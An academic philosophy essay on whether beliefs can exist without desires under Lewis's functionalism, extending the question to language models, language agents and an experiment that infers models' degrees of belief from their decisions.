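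Block calls it a fallacy to infer, from the lack of a principled line between links that define a state and links that don't, that either all of them define it or none do. No principled line separates bald men from the rest, and a bald man can have some hairs, but we don't conclude that everyone is bald. He still thinks the all-or-none argument has some merit. If a link can define a state only by being true in virtue of meaning, and there are no such truths, then holists have the same problem as anyone who picks out a few defining links. Block responds by denying that defining links must be true in virtue of meaning. This lets a defender of the four-step argument say that the link to desire is clearly a defining link, even though other cases are unclear.

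Defining mental states by all their links has the awkward consequence that two people who differ only slightly may share none. Block's example is two people in pain, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". The choice of word can matter mentally, because someone might have a policy of saying one and not the other. If pain is whatever occupies its exact place in a theory of the whole mind, the two people's pains are different states. Their desires to avoid pain then differ too, as do the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on for the rest of their mental states.

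Nobody who denies beliefs to the recorder wants this result. They can reply that the link to desire is a large part of the role of belief, whereas the choice between "damn" and "darn" is a tiny part. I think this is correct, but it depends on how much of the role is missing, which is what a partial score measures. A defender of the argument needs to show that losing the link to desire differs in kind from losing many smaller links.

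### Whether desire belongs to the definition of belief

The first premise is that the link to desire, P4 in the six-platitude theory, helps to define belief. To examine this, we can use Papineau's three groups of assumptions that people make about a term: those that definitely contribute to its definition, those that definitely do not, and those whose status nothing settles. For example, the definition of "atom" might definitely include being the smallest part of matter that chemistry can separate, while nothing settles whether it includes having a nucleus.

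The unsettled assumptions usually do no harm. If exactly one thing satisfies the definite assumptions, and it also satisfies the unsettled ones, the term refers to it whether or not the unsettled ones are part of the definition. Human beliefs meet this condition for P4, since the state that takes in what we perceive and draws conclusions from it also guides our action, so nobody has needed to decide whether P4 is part of the definition.

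The recorder's store is not belief if P4 is definitely an indispensable part of the definition of belief, but it may be belief if P4 is definitely not part of the definition. If it is unsettled whether P4 is part of the definition, it is also unsettled whether the store is belief. Papineau discusses a different assumption, that beliefs have a certain internal causal structure. Some models of the mind as a network of simple units seem to contradict this assumption. He concludes that if those models are right, and it is unsettled whether the assumption is part of the definition, then it is indeterminate whether "belief" refers to anything.

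He also describes how to find out which group an assumption belongs to. We ask speakers what they would say if the assumption turned out to be false. If they would say that no such things exist, the assumption is part of the definition. If they would say that the things exist but are different from what everyone had thought, it is not. If they are unsure, its status is unsettled. To test P4, we would describe the recorder and ask whether it believes what it has stored. I suspect many people would be unsure, in which case the first premise is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

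When a case of this kind comes up, Papineau recommends refining the definition, but he doubts that anything makes one refinement the right one. Scientists once wrongly thought of both electricity and caloric, the supposed stuff of heat, as fluids that flowed between bodies. We now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't, and he suspects that this depended largely on whether scientists wanted to continue a tradition or break with it. The verdict on the recorder could likewise be a decision about how to use a word. Until someone makes that decision, it would be indeterminate whether the recorder is a believer, which is different from its being a partial believer with two thirds of what belief requires.

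Lewis defines all the mental terms from one list, so P4 enters the definition of "belief" if it enters the definition of "desire". Papineau warns against assuming that related terms always share a defining theory. The word "atom" presumably appears in the definition of "electron", but we can arguably say what atoms are without mentioning electrons. Someone could similarly hold that desire is what combines with belief to produce action, while belief is a matter of taking in information and reasoning with it. P4 would then help define only "desire".

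Some theories of belief start from what happens to information. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that these relations are fixed by the generalizations that govern how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed. The recorder acquires, stores and changes its representations. But these generalizations come from psychology, and some concern dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. If we change our beliefs partly to relieve that discomfort, something like desire may already be part of how belief works. Their theory is also not an interpretation of the platitudes, so it could show that the recorder has beliefs without showing that Lewis's definition of belief omits desire.

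Hunter goes further in *The Nature of Believing*. He describes a standard picture in which beliefs represent the world and interact with desires, intentions and emotions to bring about rational action. He considers both parts of this picture ill-founded. If he is right, belief has no causal role of this sort, so the first premise is false. But Lewis's whole method of definition would also fail for the same reason, leaving no roles to score.

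Within Lewis's theory, the premise seems to me hard to give up. *The Theory-Theory*, a chapter of Stephen Stich's book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), explains why. A pricking pain in the finger has a typical cause, a pinprick, and typical effects, such as pulling the hand away. Most beliefs have neither: no particular stimulus typically causes people to believe that Mozart was a Freemason, and believing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) doesn't cause people to do much. For such beliefs, most of the causal links that common sense supplies are through inference and practical reasoning. In Stich's example of practical reasoning, someone who wants to go to New Zealand and learns that she needs a visa comes to want a visa. Without the connection to desire, most beliefs lose one of these two main kinds of link.

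### Whether a disposition needs its partner

According to the second premise, no state plays the role of belief unless another plays the role of desire. One could object that a state can have a disposition that is never triggered, just as salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. Perhaps the recorder's store would likewise guide action if the recorder wanted anything.

A functionalist already has to count effects that never occur. *The Theory-Theory* points out that nobody has ever believed that Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles, so this belief has no actual causes or effects, and hence no typical ones. Stich presents this as an objection to defining each belief by its typical causes and effects. The natural answer is to define the belief by what it would do if somebody had it. Lewis's treatment of belief as a single relation to many propositions also helps, since people do have plenty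 of other beliefs. Once we count what a state would do, we need a reason not to count what the recorder's store would do if the recorder had desires.

One reason is that the condition is too generous. A telephone directory would meet it, since it would also guide action if connected to a suitable reader who wanted to make calls. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, sees a similar danger in defining desires by dispositions. He argues that if a disposition's triggering conditions can be broad enough, we can always say that a person with a desire is disposed to act, because she would bring about what she wants if she were able to. He therefore narrows the conditions that may count as triggers.

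We can do the same for the recorder, changing as little as possible. Suppose it has recorded other machines and stored which movements lead where. An engineer then connects it to the goal register and motors from a homing device. If the store now steers the motors towards the goal without further changes, it already had the power to guide action and lacked only a goal. If the engineer also has to write a program that searches the store and works out what to do, that power belongs to the new program at least as much as to the store. Two recorders that answer every question identically could differ in this respect, so an examiner would have to look inside them or try the experiment.

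A recorder that passed this test would still not meet Lewis's definition, which requires an actual state in the place of desire, so the second premise is true of that definition. But passing would show that the store has the causal power P4 describes, just as dry salt has the power to dissolve. It would then be wrong to infer that nothing in the recorder plays even part of the role of belief.

### Splitting the role

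Even a store that fails the engineer's test does some of what belief does. To see how much, we can remove desire and every platitude that mentions it. The Ramsey sentence for what remains is

∃x ∃y [P1(x) and P2(x, y) and P3(y)]

where x takes the place of perceiving and y of believing. The recorder makes this true, and so satisfies two of the three platitudes about belief.

Some roles leave no such remainder. Suppose the only platitude about disappointment is that it arises when someone wants q and comes to believe that q won't happen. A being without desires cannot be partly disappointed in this sense, because that platitude mentions desire. If m platitudes mention a role and j of them also mention a missing partner role, at most m − j remain for a state to satisfy. For disappointment, m and j are both 1, so none remain. In the six-platitude theory, m is 3 and j is 1 for belief, so two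 remain. So disappointment is like marriage, while belief is more like a duet. Step 3 of the argument would be correct about disappointment, but applying it to belief ignores the links belief has that don't involve desire.

Lewis describes a system much like the recorder in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983). He imagines a smart data bank that can be told things, store them, reason with them and answer questions. He uses it to address a different question, whether someone who has never tasted Vegemite lacks information or only abilities. He says nothing about the data bank's desires and doesn't say that it believes anything. But he readily says that it has information and can reason with it, which are the activities P2 and P3 describe.

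A holist can answer that they are parts of belief only when they occur in a being that also wants and acts. A spreadsheet connected to a thermometer takes in readings and calculates results from them, so if the recorder scores two thirds for belief, the spreadsheet may get the same score. I think the problem is the list rather than the score, because three platitudes are far too few to separate believers from spreadsheets. A fuller list would include revising old beliefs in the light of new evidence and combining any two beliefs in an inference. The spreadsheet would fail most of these additions, but the recorder might pass them without having any desires.

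The outputs of such a system are weaker evidence than they look, because what people say depends on their desires as well as their beliefs. *The Theory-Theory* gives the example of John, who believes that snow is white but may not agree when someone says so unless he wants to let that person know what he thinks. The recorder has no wish to let anyone know anything, so its "yes" is not a sincere assertion like John's, and an examiner should treat it as a reading from the store.

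### Belonging to a kind that has desires

Lewis had another way of allowing a state to count as mental when it does not play its role. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he describes a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to avoid it. A simple functionalism identifies being in pain with being in a state that plays the pain role, so it implies that such a man is impossible. Lewis proposes instead that someone is in pain if he is in the state that occupies the pain role in the appropriate population.

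*David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, sets out Lewis's four criteria for choosing that population. It might be our own, because "pain" is our word. It might be one the individual belongs to, one in which the individual is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. An ordinary person in pain meets all four criteria. A Martian with a different physiology meets all but the first. The madman is exceptional among humans, but the other three criteria favour the human population.

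Lewis (1983), in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends this treatment to belief and desire with an example about calculators. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If one of them has a factory defect, so that the state lacks its usual effects, we would still say that it has the number in register 17 when it is in that state. By the same reasoning, Karl, the man with several competing interpretations, might believe himself a fool, even though nobody who studied him in isolation would interpret him that way.

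On this view, a human being who lost all her desires could keep her beliefs, because in other human beings the same states combine with desires to produce action. Step 3 of the argument would then be false of her. Lewis's reply doesn't apply to the recorder, since its whole kind lacks desires. But suppose a factory makes robots that want things and act, and one comes out with a broken goal register. It could be identical inside to a machine that another factory built as a recorder. On Lewis's reply, the broken robot has beliefs because of how the same states work in other robots of its kind, while the recorder has none. A scorer who uses this reply therefore needs to know a system's kind as well as how it works.

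Lewis accepts some of this difficulty. He is drawn both to the idea that Karl's beliefs depend only on Karl and to the idea that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its role, but he thinks no theory can fully respect both. He compromises by allowing that an exceptional individual may have a state that doesn't play its role at all, as long as such failures are rare. Schwitzgebel's title points to an uncomfortable consequence of this view. If enough of the normal members of a population died, the exceptional ones would become the norm, and a state could stop being pain in someone in whom nothing had changed, just as a state could stop being a belief.

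It may also be unclear which kind is relevant. Lewis says that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that broader and narrower kinds give conflicting results. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper by Edward Elliott, argues that the problem is much worse. One individual makes almost no difference to statistics about a large population. So for any person and any coherent set of beliefs and desires, there is likely to be a scheme of interpretation that fits the population as well as any other and gives her that set. Lewis could try to block such schemes by requiring, as he suggests in the postscripts, that they identify each attitude with a certain partial physical state. A scheme could not then treat one person differently from others in the same state, though it could still make use of any states that only she has.

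### What a partial score could measure

Accounts on which belief comes in degrees suggest that a partial score for the recorder's beliefs does measure something, contrary to the fourth step. On Schwitzgebel's account, for example, believing something means having enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Owens (2014), who defends a version of this view, describes them as dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways in certain circumstances.

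Schwitzgebel describes in-between cases, where someone has some of the dispositions associated with a belief and lacks others. For example, a man who is slowly forgetting the name of a college acquaintance can't produce it when asked, but he would pick it out from a list and might even say it without thinking. Once we have fully described what he would and wouldn't do, there need be no further fact about whether he believes that this was the acquaintance's name.

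We could describe the recorder in the same way. It is disposed to draw many of the conclusions that go with believing that the street is wet. It is not disposed to fetch boots, except perhaps in the conditional sense that the engineer's test examines, and we have no reason to think it would feel surprised to find the street dry. A partial score would summarize this profile.

The man who is forgetting a name has countless other beliefs and desires, so although his case shows that a person can be between believing and not believing one particular thing, it doesn't show that a system can be between having beliefs and having none. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who criticize Schwitzgebel's account, would also object to describing belief as a profile of dispositions. If a belief is a relation to a stored representation, the dispositions may be only symptoms of it, and a low score may reflect obstacles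 to using the representation rather than a lesser degree of believing.

Holists also have a reason to allow degrees. If every inference affects what a belief is about, someone who accepts a sentence and later rejects it seems to have changed its meaning, so he never rejects what he once accepted. Block and Gilbert Harman proposed replacing sameness of meaning with a scale of similarity. The recorder's state could then be somewhat similar to a human belief without being the same state. But Block admits that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate to one another. This gap matters more for scoring than the fourth step does. The recorder, which never acts on its state, satisfies two of the three platitudes about belief. An agent that perceives and acts on what it perceives but never draws an inference would also score two thirds, even though its state plays a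 different role.

### Minds that cannot act

Each thought experiment or clinical case lacks a different link, so the premises can be tested separately. The best-known imaginary example is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be in the head and excludes observable behaviour. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They are deeply interested in the weather and have sensations, beliefs and desires about it, but they cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to do so.

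The Weather Watchers have desires, so they are not a case of belief without desire. They lack the link from belief and desire to behaviour. They bear on the first premise because, according to P4, belief and desire together produce action. If Weather Watchers are possible, producing action cannot be essential to either state. Belief and desire could still affect each other. For example, a Weather Watcher who hopes for sun and learns that it will rain may be disappointed. So the example allows us to keep the connection between belief and desire while giving up their connection to action.

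On the six-platitude theory, the Weather Watchers satisfy P1, P2 and P3 but fail P4 and P6, which mention behaviour. If their desires come from needs, such as a need for rain at their roots, they also satisfy P5. That makes four of the six, just enough to meet the cluster clause. Without P5 they satisfy only three, the same number as the recorder. Lewis's appeal to kinds would not help them, since no member of the species acts. They could easily fail on a longer list with more platitudes about behaviour, and a defender of Lewis would then have to say either that Strawson has described something impossible or that the list has too many of these platitudes.

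Some patients with brain damage come closer to belief without desire. In akinetic mutism, a patient lies awake, and her eyes may follow people around the room, but she hardly moves or speaks, though she is not paralysed. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes a woman with this condition after a stroke affecting her frontal lobes. With much coaxing she might give her own name or her husband's. After she recovered, she said she had been silent because she had nothing to say, not because she felt unable to speak.

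Loss of psychic self-activation is a milder condition in which patients do almost nothing on their own initiative but respond when prompted. Laplane and colleagues (1984), in *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia*, described three patients whose inertia external stimulation could dramatically reverse. The patients did well on neuropsychological tests, so they still had much of their knowledge and could reason with it when asked.

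These patients count against the second premise as a claim about what a state can do, because their knowledge could still guide what they said and did, and a request from another person was enough to bring it into use. They also count against the third step, because their states kept the links to perception and inference and because the patients belong to a kind in which such states normally work with desires. But a patient who answers a question may want to oblige the examiner, and two of Laplane's three patients had repetitive activities resembling compulsions, which suggests that some drives remained. Perhaps the patients had desires that failed to start action. Damasio's patient gave her account from memory after recovering, so we can't tell from it how much she understood while she was ill. The cases show that knowledge can survive a severe loss of motivation in human beings, but not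 that it could exist in a being that had never wanted anything.

### Wanting without perceiving

The same four steps should work for perception as well as desire. Suppose a machine leaves the factory with some information and some needs but no working senses. It draws conclusions, forms desires for what would meet its needs, and moves in ways that its information indicates will satisfy those desires. It satisfies P3, P4 and P5 but fails P1 and P2. If it has swivelling cameras that don't work, and turns them towards where it expects to find what it wants, it also satisfies P6, read as a platitude about behaviour, and scores four out of six. If it was built without cameras, it fails P6 and scores three.

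This machine bears on the first premise, but with perception in place of desire. P2 has as good a claim as P4 to be part of the definition of belief. So anyone who concludes that the recorder does not even partly believe anything because it lacks desires should conclude the same about this machine because it lacks perceptions. Someone who accepts only the first conclusion has to explain why desire matters more to belief than perception does.

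If anything, the lack of perception seems to me more serious than the lack of desire. The camera connects the recorder's store to a particular street, so we can say that the store is about that street and is right or wrong. The machine without senses may have an accurate map of a town, but its history need not connect the map to that town rather than to another with the same layout. It can walk into a wall repeatedly without its information changing. We could say that its map is about the place where its movements would succeed, so that action supplies the connection that perception supplies for the recorder. That answer depends more on desire, because success here means getting what the machine wants, and we can't give the same answer for the recorder. So neither perception nor desire seems to be needed for every belief-like state, but a state with neither would have no link to anything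 outside the system.

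## Inferring one attitude from another in language models

If belief, desire and action belong together, someone who finds one of them in a being can infer the rest, though a being that lacks one may for that reason lack the others. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make this kind of inference about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks learn from enormous collections of human writing to produce text in response to text. Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT answers questions, and conclude that it knows, believes, wants and plans things, much as people do.

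### From an answer to a full set of attitudes

Cappelen and Dever's argument begins with what any user can see. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells her that the answer is Paris. It also plans weekends, edits drafts and accepts corrections. Cappelen and Dever then add seven links between mental features. The first two columns of the table list these links, and the third gives an assessment of how much each one adds.

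| If a system... | then it... | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how they combine | little, since understanding a question includes this |
| reliably answers questions on a topic correctly | knows things about the topic | a claim about why the answers are correct |
| knows something | believes it | nothing, if knowing includes believing |
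| answers questions | acts | nothing, since answering is a kind of action |
| acts | has intentions that shape the action | a claim about what guides the output |
| has intentions | has the goal of realizing them | little, since intending something is close to having it as a goal |
| can choose actions to reach goals and answers to fit questions | can reason | a claim about how it arrives at its answers |

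Desire appears in the conclusion but in none of the links. Cappelen and Dever derive it later from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's joint definition of belief and desire. For Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. So a system that has beliefs and acts on them presumably has desires too.

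A critic may object that desire requires a capacity for pleasure, which ChatGPT lacks. Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes want things without taking pleasure in them, and that pleasure may be just a state that motivates. If neither reply works, they argue that ChatGPT has desires, so if desires require pleasure, it has pleasure too.

They defend this move with a murder case. We suspect that Smith murdered Jones, and a sceptic points out that the murderer must have owned a gun. If we have Smith's signed confession, and the sceptic knows only that most people in the area don't own guns, we should conclude that Smith owns one. But if we know only that Smith owed Jones money, and a careful search finds no gun, we should start to doubt his guilt.

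So when one attitude is linked to another, evidence for the first can support attributing the second, and doubt about the second can count against the first. The link alone does not settle which inference to make. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, argue that language models cannot make assertions because they have no interests. Nothing is good or bad for them, so nobody can sanction them, and an asserter must be open to sanction. Someone who accepted all seven links in the table could similarly argue that ChatGPT does not really answer questions because it has no goals.

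Cappelen and Dever treat the links as evidence and take no position on whether the links are part of the nature of the attitudes. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they allow that something could answer questions without having a mind. The recorder, for example, answers questions, so we would infer from the links that it has intentions and goals. We know that this is wrong only because we stipulated that the recorder has no desires, which we can't do for a language model.

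### Several conclusions from one kind of observation

The chain reaches several conclusions, since knowing, intending and reasoning are different things, but that doesn't mean there are several pieces of evidence for a mind. If ChatGPT turned out not to understand or answer questions, the whole chain would lose its support, like the examiner's three ticks for the recorder.

Some of the conclusions are also redundant. If knowing something includes believing it, as most philosophers think, then a scorer who has given a mark for knowledge has already given one for belief. Likewise, if answering is a way of acting, a mark for answering is already a mark for acting.

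Cappelen and Dever also say that the parts of a mind reinforce one another. The case for beliefs is stronger where there are actions for them to guide, as is the case for actions where there are reasons, for reasons where there are statements, and for statements where there are beliefs. This is true if each part has evidence of its own. But someone who infers fire from smoke, and heat from fire, can't then cite the heat as further evidence of fire unless she has measured it.

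The first step, from answering to acting, depends on what "answer" means. If it means producing the words that a correct answer would contain, ChatGPT clearly answers questions, but so does a printed quiz sheet with the solutions on the back, so answering doesn't imply acting. If it means telling somebody something on purpose, answering does imply acting, but the observation that ChatGPT answers questions already includes most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

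Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put well above 99 per cent, and that a great many people judge that language models say and believe things. In a footnote, they consider the objection that people may only be good at recognizing other people, who nearly always have minds. If so, their success tells us little about how they would do with something that talks like a person and isn't one. Cappelen and Dever reply that our methods of detection don't seem to depend on bodily form, since readers readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures quite unlike us. But those readers know from the author that the creature thinks. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect assumptions drawn from the human case. Inferring one attitude from another has the same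 weakness, because correct answers, intentions and desires go together in human beings but may not in a system built differently.

Cappelen and Dever argue that if Claude answers correctly but doesn't know anything, its success looks like a fluke. But in a later chapter they offer a rough model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. On this model, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and there need not be an earlier state behind the inclination. If that is right, the belief can't do much to explain the answer. A sceptic can accept the same inclination, explain it by the model's training, and decline to call it belief.

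Cappelen and Dever do have separate evidence for goals. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers that determine a network's output, keeping what scores well and changing what scores badly. They compare this to natural selection, which gave the heart the function of circulating blood. They think that training gives a model the aim of saying true things, because most people who write are trying to say something true. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a conversation, so it could support a separate mark. But the philosopher Emma Borg, whom they quote, thinks that the norm for a model's outputs is plausibility, not truth, since models support their false claims with fabricated evidence. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also make things up and reason badly.

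This disagreement over goals is also a disagreement over beliefs, because we need to know a model's goal to infer its beliefs from what it says. When a model says that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, this suggests that it believes so if its goal is to say what is true. If its goal is to say what sounds plausible, this suggests only that it thinks the sentence sounds plausible.

### Beliefs and goals stored as text

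A designer can try to settle both in advance. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences. Their main example is a set of agents from 2023 that Park and colleagues built to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written backstory. The program adds descriptions of what the agent observes to a file called the memory stream. The language model rates the importance of these memories, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day.

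One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like, and it used their replies in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when a sentence with that content is in its memory stream, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that...". They then apply Lewis's theory in a single step, arguing that because the designers meant these sentences to work as the platitudes of folk psychology describe, the agents would seem to have beliefs and desires on Lewis's account.

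On the six-platitude theory, this is largely right. If we count the descriptions of its surroundings as perceptions, the agent satisfies P1. It stores what it observes (P2), draws conclusions (P3) and uses what it has stored to act on its goals (P4). It also uses its goals to decide which new observations deserve attention, which is close to P6. It fails P5 because its basic goals come from the backstory rather than from an unmet need. Satisfying five of the six platitudes is enough to meet the cluster clause.

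Labelling a file "desire" doesn't make its contents desires. If the program sends the file to the planner as a list of goals, the designers can rename it without affecting what the agent does. In Smallville, however, beliefs and desires share one memory stream, and the words "You desire that" help the language model to treat a sentence as a goal. If an invented word replaced "desire", the model might ignore the sentence. The agent could still have a desire and not just the name of one, because Lewis requires a state that causes what desires cause, and a sentence can do that through the way the model responds to its words.

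One complication for the claim that these sentences fill both roles is that "You desire that there be a party" is a statement about the agent, stored in its memory stream. By Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's criteria, the sentence is therefore both the desire for a party and the belief that the agent has this desire. The agent could never want something without believing that it wanted it, or be wrong about what it wanted, whereas a person can have either state without the other. An examiner who gave the agent one mark for having a goal and another for knowing its own goals would be counting the same line of text twice.

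The other complication is that the agent has a second store of information besides the memory stream. The language model has learned from its training that parties need guests, so nobody has to write this into the stream. If the agent acts on that information, the model's internal settings also play part of the role of belief. The two stores may conflict, as the recorder's did, and here P4 doesn't decide between them, since both guide what the agent does. Lewis could treat them together as one larger state, but that state would no longer be the one the designers labelled.

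So the design gives a reason to expect that the sentences fill the roles. An experiment could confirm this by changing one sentence at a time and watching what the agent does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says there is little evidence yet on how memory, tools and action affect questions about the mental states of such systems. It also treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence, so asking the agent what it wants would not replace the experiment.

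### Contact with the world and undemanding attitudes

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a reason for caution about simpler systems. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't find out whether a pot is full of water by walking over and looking into it, as a person can. For Shanahan, the original home of the word "belief" is in situations where someone engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what she says and does. He doesn't mean this as a theory of what belief is, and he accepts casual remarks about what ChatGPT "thinks". He adds that less caution is gradually needed as designers add capabilities.

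The pot scene combines platitudes P1, P2 and P4. Someone sees the pot, comes to believe that it is empty and fills it. Cappelen and Dever reply that a language model has contact with the world through its training text, whose writers saw and described things. They suggest that this contact could be an unfamiliar form of perception. It may explain how the word "Paris" in a model's output can refer to Paris, but Shanahan's point is about finding out whether this particular pot is full now. A user can tell the chatbot that it is, and people also learn most of what they know from others, but the chatbot can't check for itself. A language agent with a camera and wheels could, so the objection doesn't justify denying beliefs to every system built around a language model.

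Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a position between Cappelen and Dever's and the sceptics'. They hold that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to attribute to language models those mental states that we can understand in metaphysically undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. Attributing conscious experience, which is more demanding, calls for more caution. They reject two common quick arguments for scepticism, one from the failures of language models and one from how developers made them. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning.

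This position would stop Cappelen and Dever's chain before it reached felt pleasure. Whether it can do so depends on how we define desire. According to the hedonic theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If so, desire is as demanding as pleasure, and belief may become demanding too if we define it partly by how it interacts with desire. The modest view therefore needs a definition of belief and desire that leaves out feeling. Stalnaker's definition leaves it out, but Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes it, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that his account would still allow a system without experiences to be a borderline believer.

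*Chatting with Bots* (2024) similarly finds a reasonable case that language models partly understand many concepts, some of them perhaps better than a young child does, though it accepts that fully grasping some concepts may require sensing and moving about in the world. It also notes that even writers who urge caution about the existing results treat it as an open empirical question whether the models have belief-like representations.

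### Measuring belief through decisions

One approach to that question is to test whether a model acts as though it had a single opinion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models three kinds of problem. In the first, the model judged whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

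There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. Three of these asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. If a model has a degree of belief about, say, whether a player is the werewolf, one number should allow us to predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z and place it between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

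logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The formula makes a "yes" more likely as z rises. The ratio of α to β fixes the threshold at which "yes" and "no" become equally likely, and a larger β makes the change from one to the other sharper.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. In a separate test, predictions for these models remained accurate on a type of problem and a way of wording decisions that were new to the statistical model. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the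 predictions. For the best models, the answer to a single question about the probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

These results suggest that a single belief-like state underlies many answers, at least in problems of this kind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the state is a belief.

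### Why the test needs a desire

To predict a decision from a belief, we need to know what the model is trying to achieve. Smolin and Wilder supplied this in 12 of the 13 decisions. Some instructions told the model to say "yes" above a stated probability. Others said how much worse it was to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm, or offered a bet that would gain r points if the event happened and lose one point if it did not. They used 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r. A model with degree of belief p that simply wants as many points as possible should accept the bet when

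p · r > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1)

The thresholds were about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The other two kinds of instruction had matching thresholds, which made it possible to see whether the wording alone changed a model's decisions.

But a model may not value the points as the instructions say. Suppose it minds losing a point λ times as much as it likes gaining one. It then accepts the bet when

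p/(1 − p) > λ/r

If we double both the odds on the left and λ, every decision stays the same. A model that thinks the event 30 per cent likely and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will therefore accept and refuse the same bets as one that thinks it about 18 per cent likely and weighs gains and losses equally. No number of bets of this kind can distinguish them. We can infer either the belief or λ from the bets if we assume a value for the other.

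Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by tying z to the models' stated probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 30 per cent and refuses a bet that pays four to one, we can infer that it gives extra weight to losses. The less capable models often had a higher threshold for acting when the decision was presented as a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could indicate risk aversion. The strongest model they show, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds.

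Inferring belief from stated probabilities also requires an assumption about desire, because what a speaker says depends on what he wants, as in Stich's example of John. Suppose a model thought an event 30 per cent likely but reported 18 per cent. If it bet according to its actual belief and weighed gains and losses equally, it would look like an honest model that cared only half as much about losses as about gains. We can treat its reports as measurements of belief only if we assume that it is disposed to report what it believes.

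Even the 13th decision, for which the instructions gave no payoffs, needs such an assumption. The condition β > 0 means that the model favours "yes" more when it is more confident that the event is real. A model that wanted to eliminate innocent players in Werewolf would do the reverse. Its decisions would be just as orderly, but an observer who assumed it wanted to eliminate the werewolf would attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

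### Separate scores for belief and desire

It would be double counting to give a model one mark for belief because its bets make sense given its goals, and another for desire because the same bets make sense given its beliefs. Both marks would rest on the same fact, that some pair of beliefs and goals fits the bets.

An experimenter can still change one factor at a time. If she changes the patient's medical data and keeps the payoffs fixed, she learns whether the model's decisions respond to evidence, and if she does the reverse, she learns whether they respond to a goal. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the less capable models have something like degrees of belief, because their decisions vary systematically with z, although their thresholds often depart from the instructions. The results could justify two separate scores, as long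 as nobody takes the second as a measure of what the model itself wants.

In this respect the models resemble the homing device. Like the engineer's test of the recorder, the instructions provide a goal and show whether the information the model already has will guide its choices. For the capable models it does, so they do well on P4. The experiment doesn't test P5, because the goals don't arise from the model's own needs. It also can't distinguish a model that wants the points from one that wants to follow instructions or one that wants nothing, since all three would make the same decisions.

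It also matters whether the scores are assigned to the trained model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a belief may belong partly to the trained model and partly to one conversation, while the payoffs in this experiment existed only in the conversation. A score that credited the trained model with both would combine attitudes that belong to different things.

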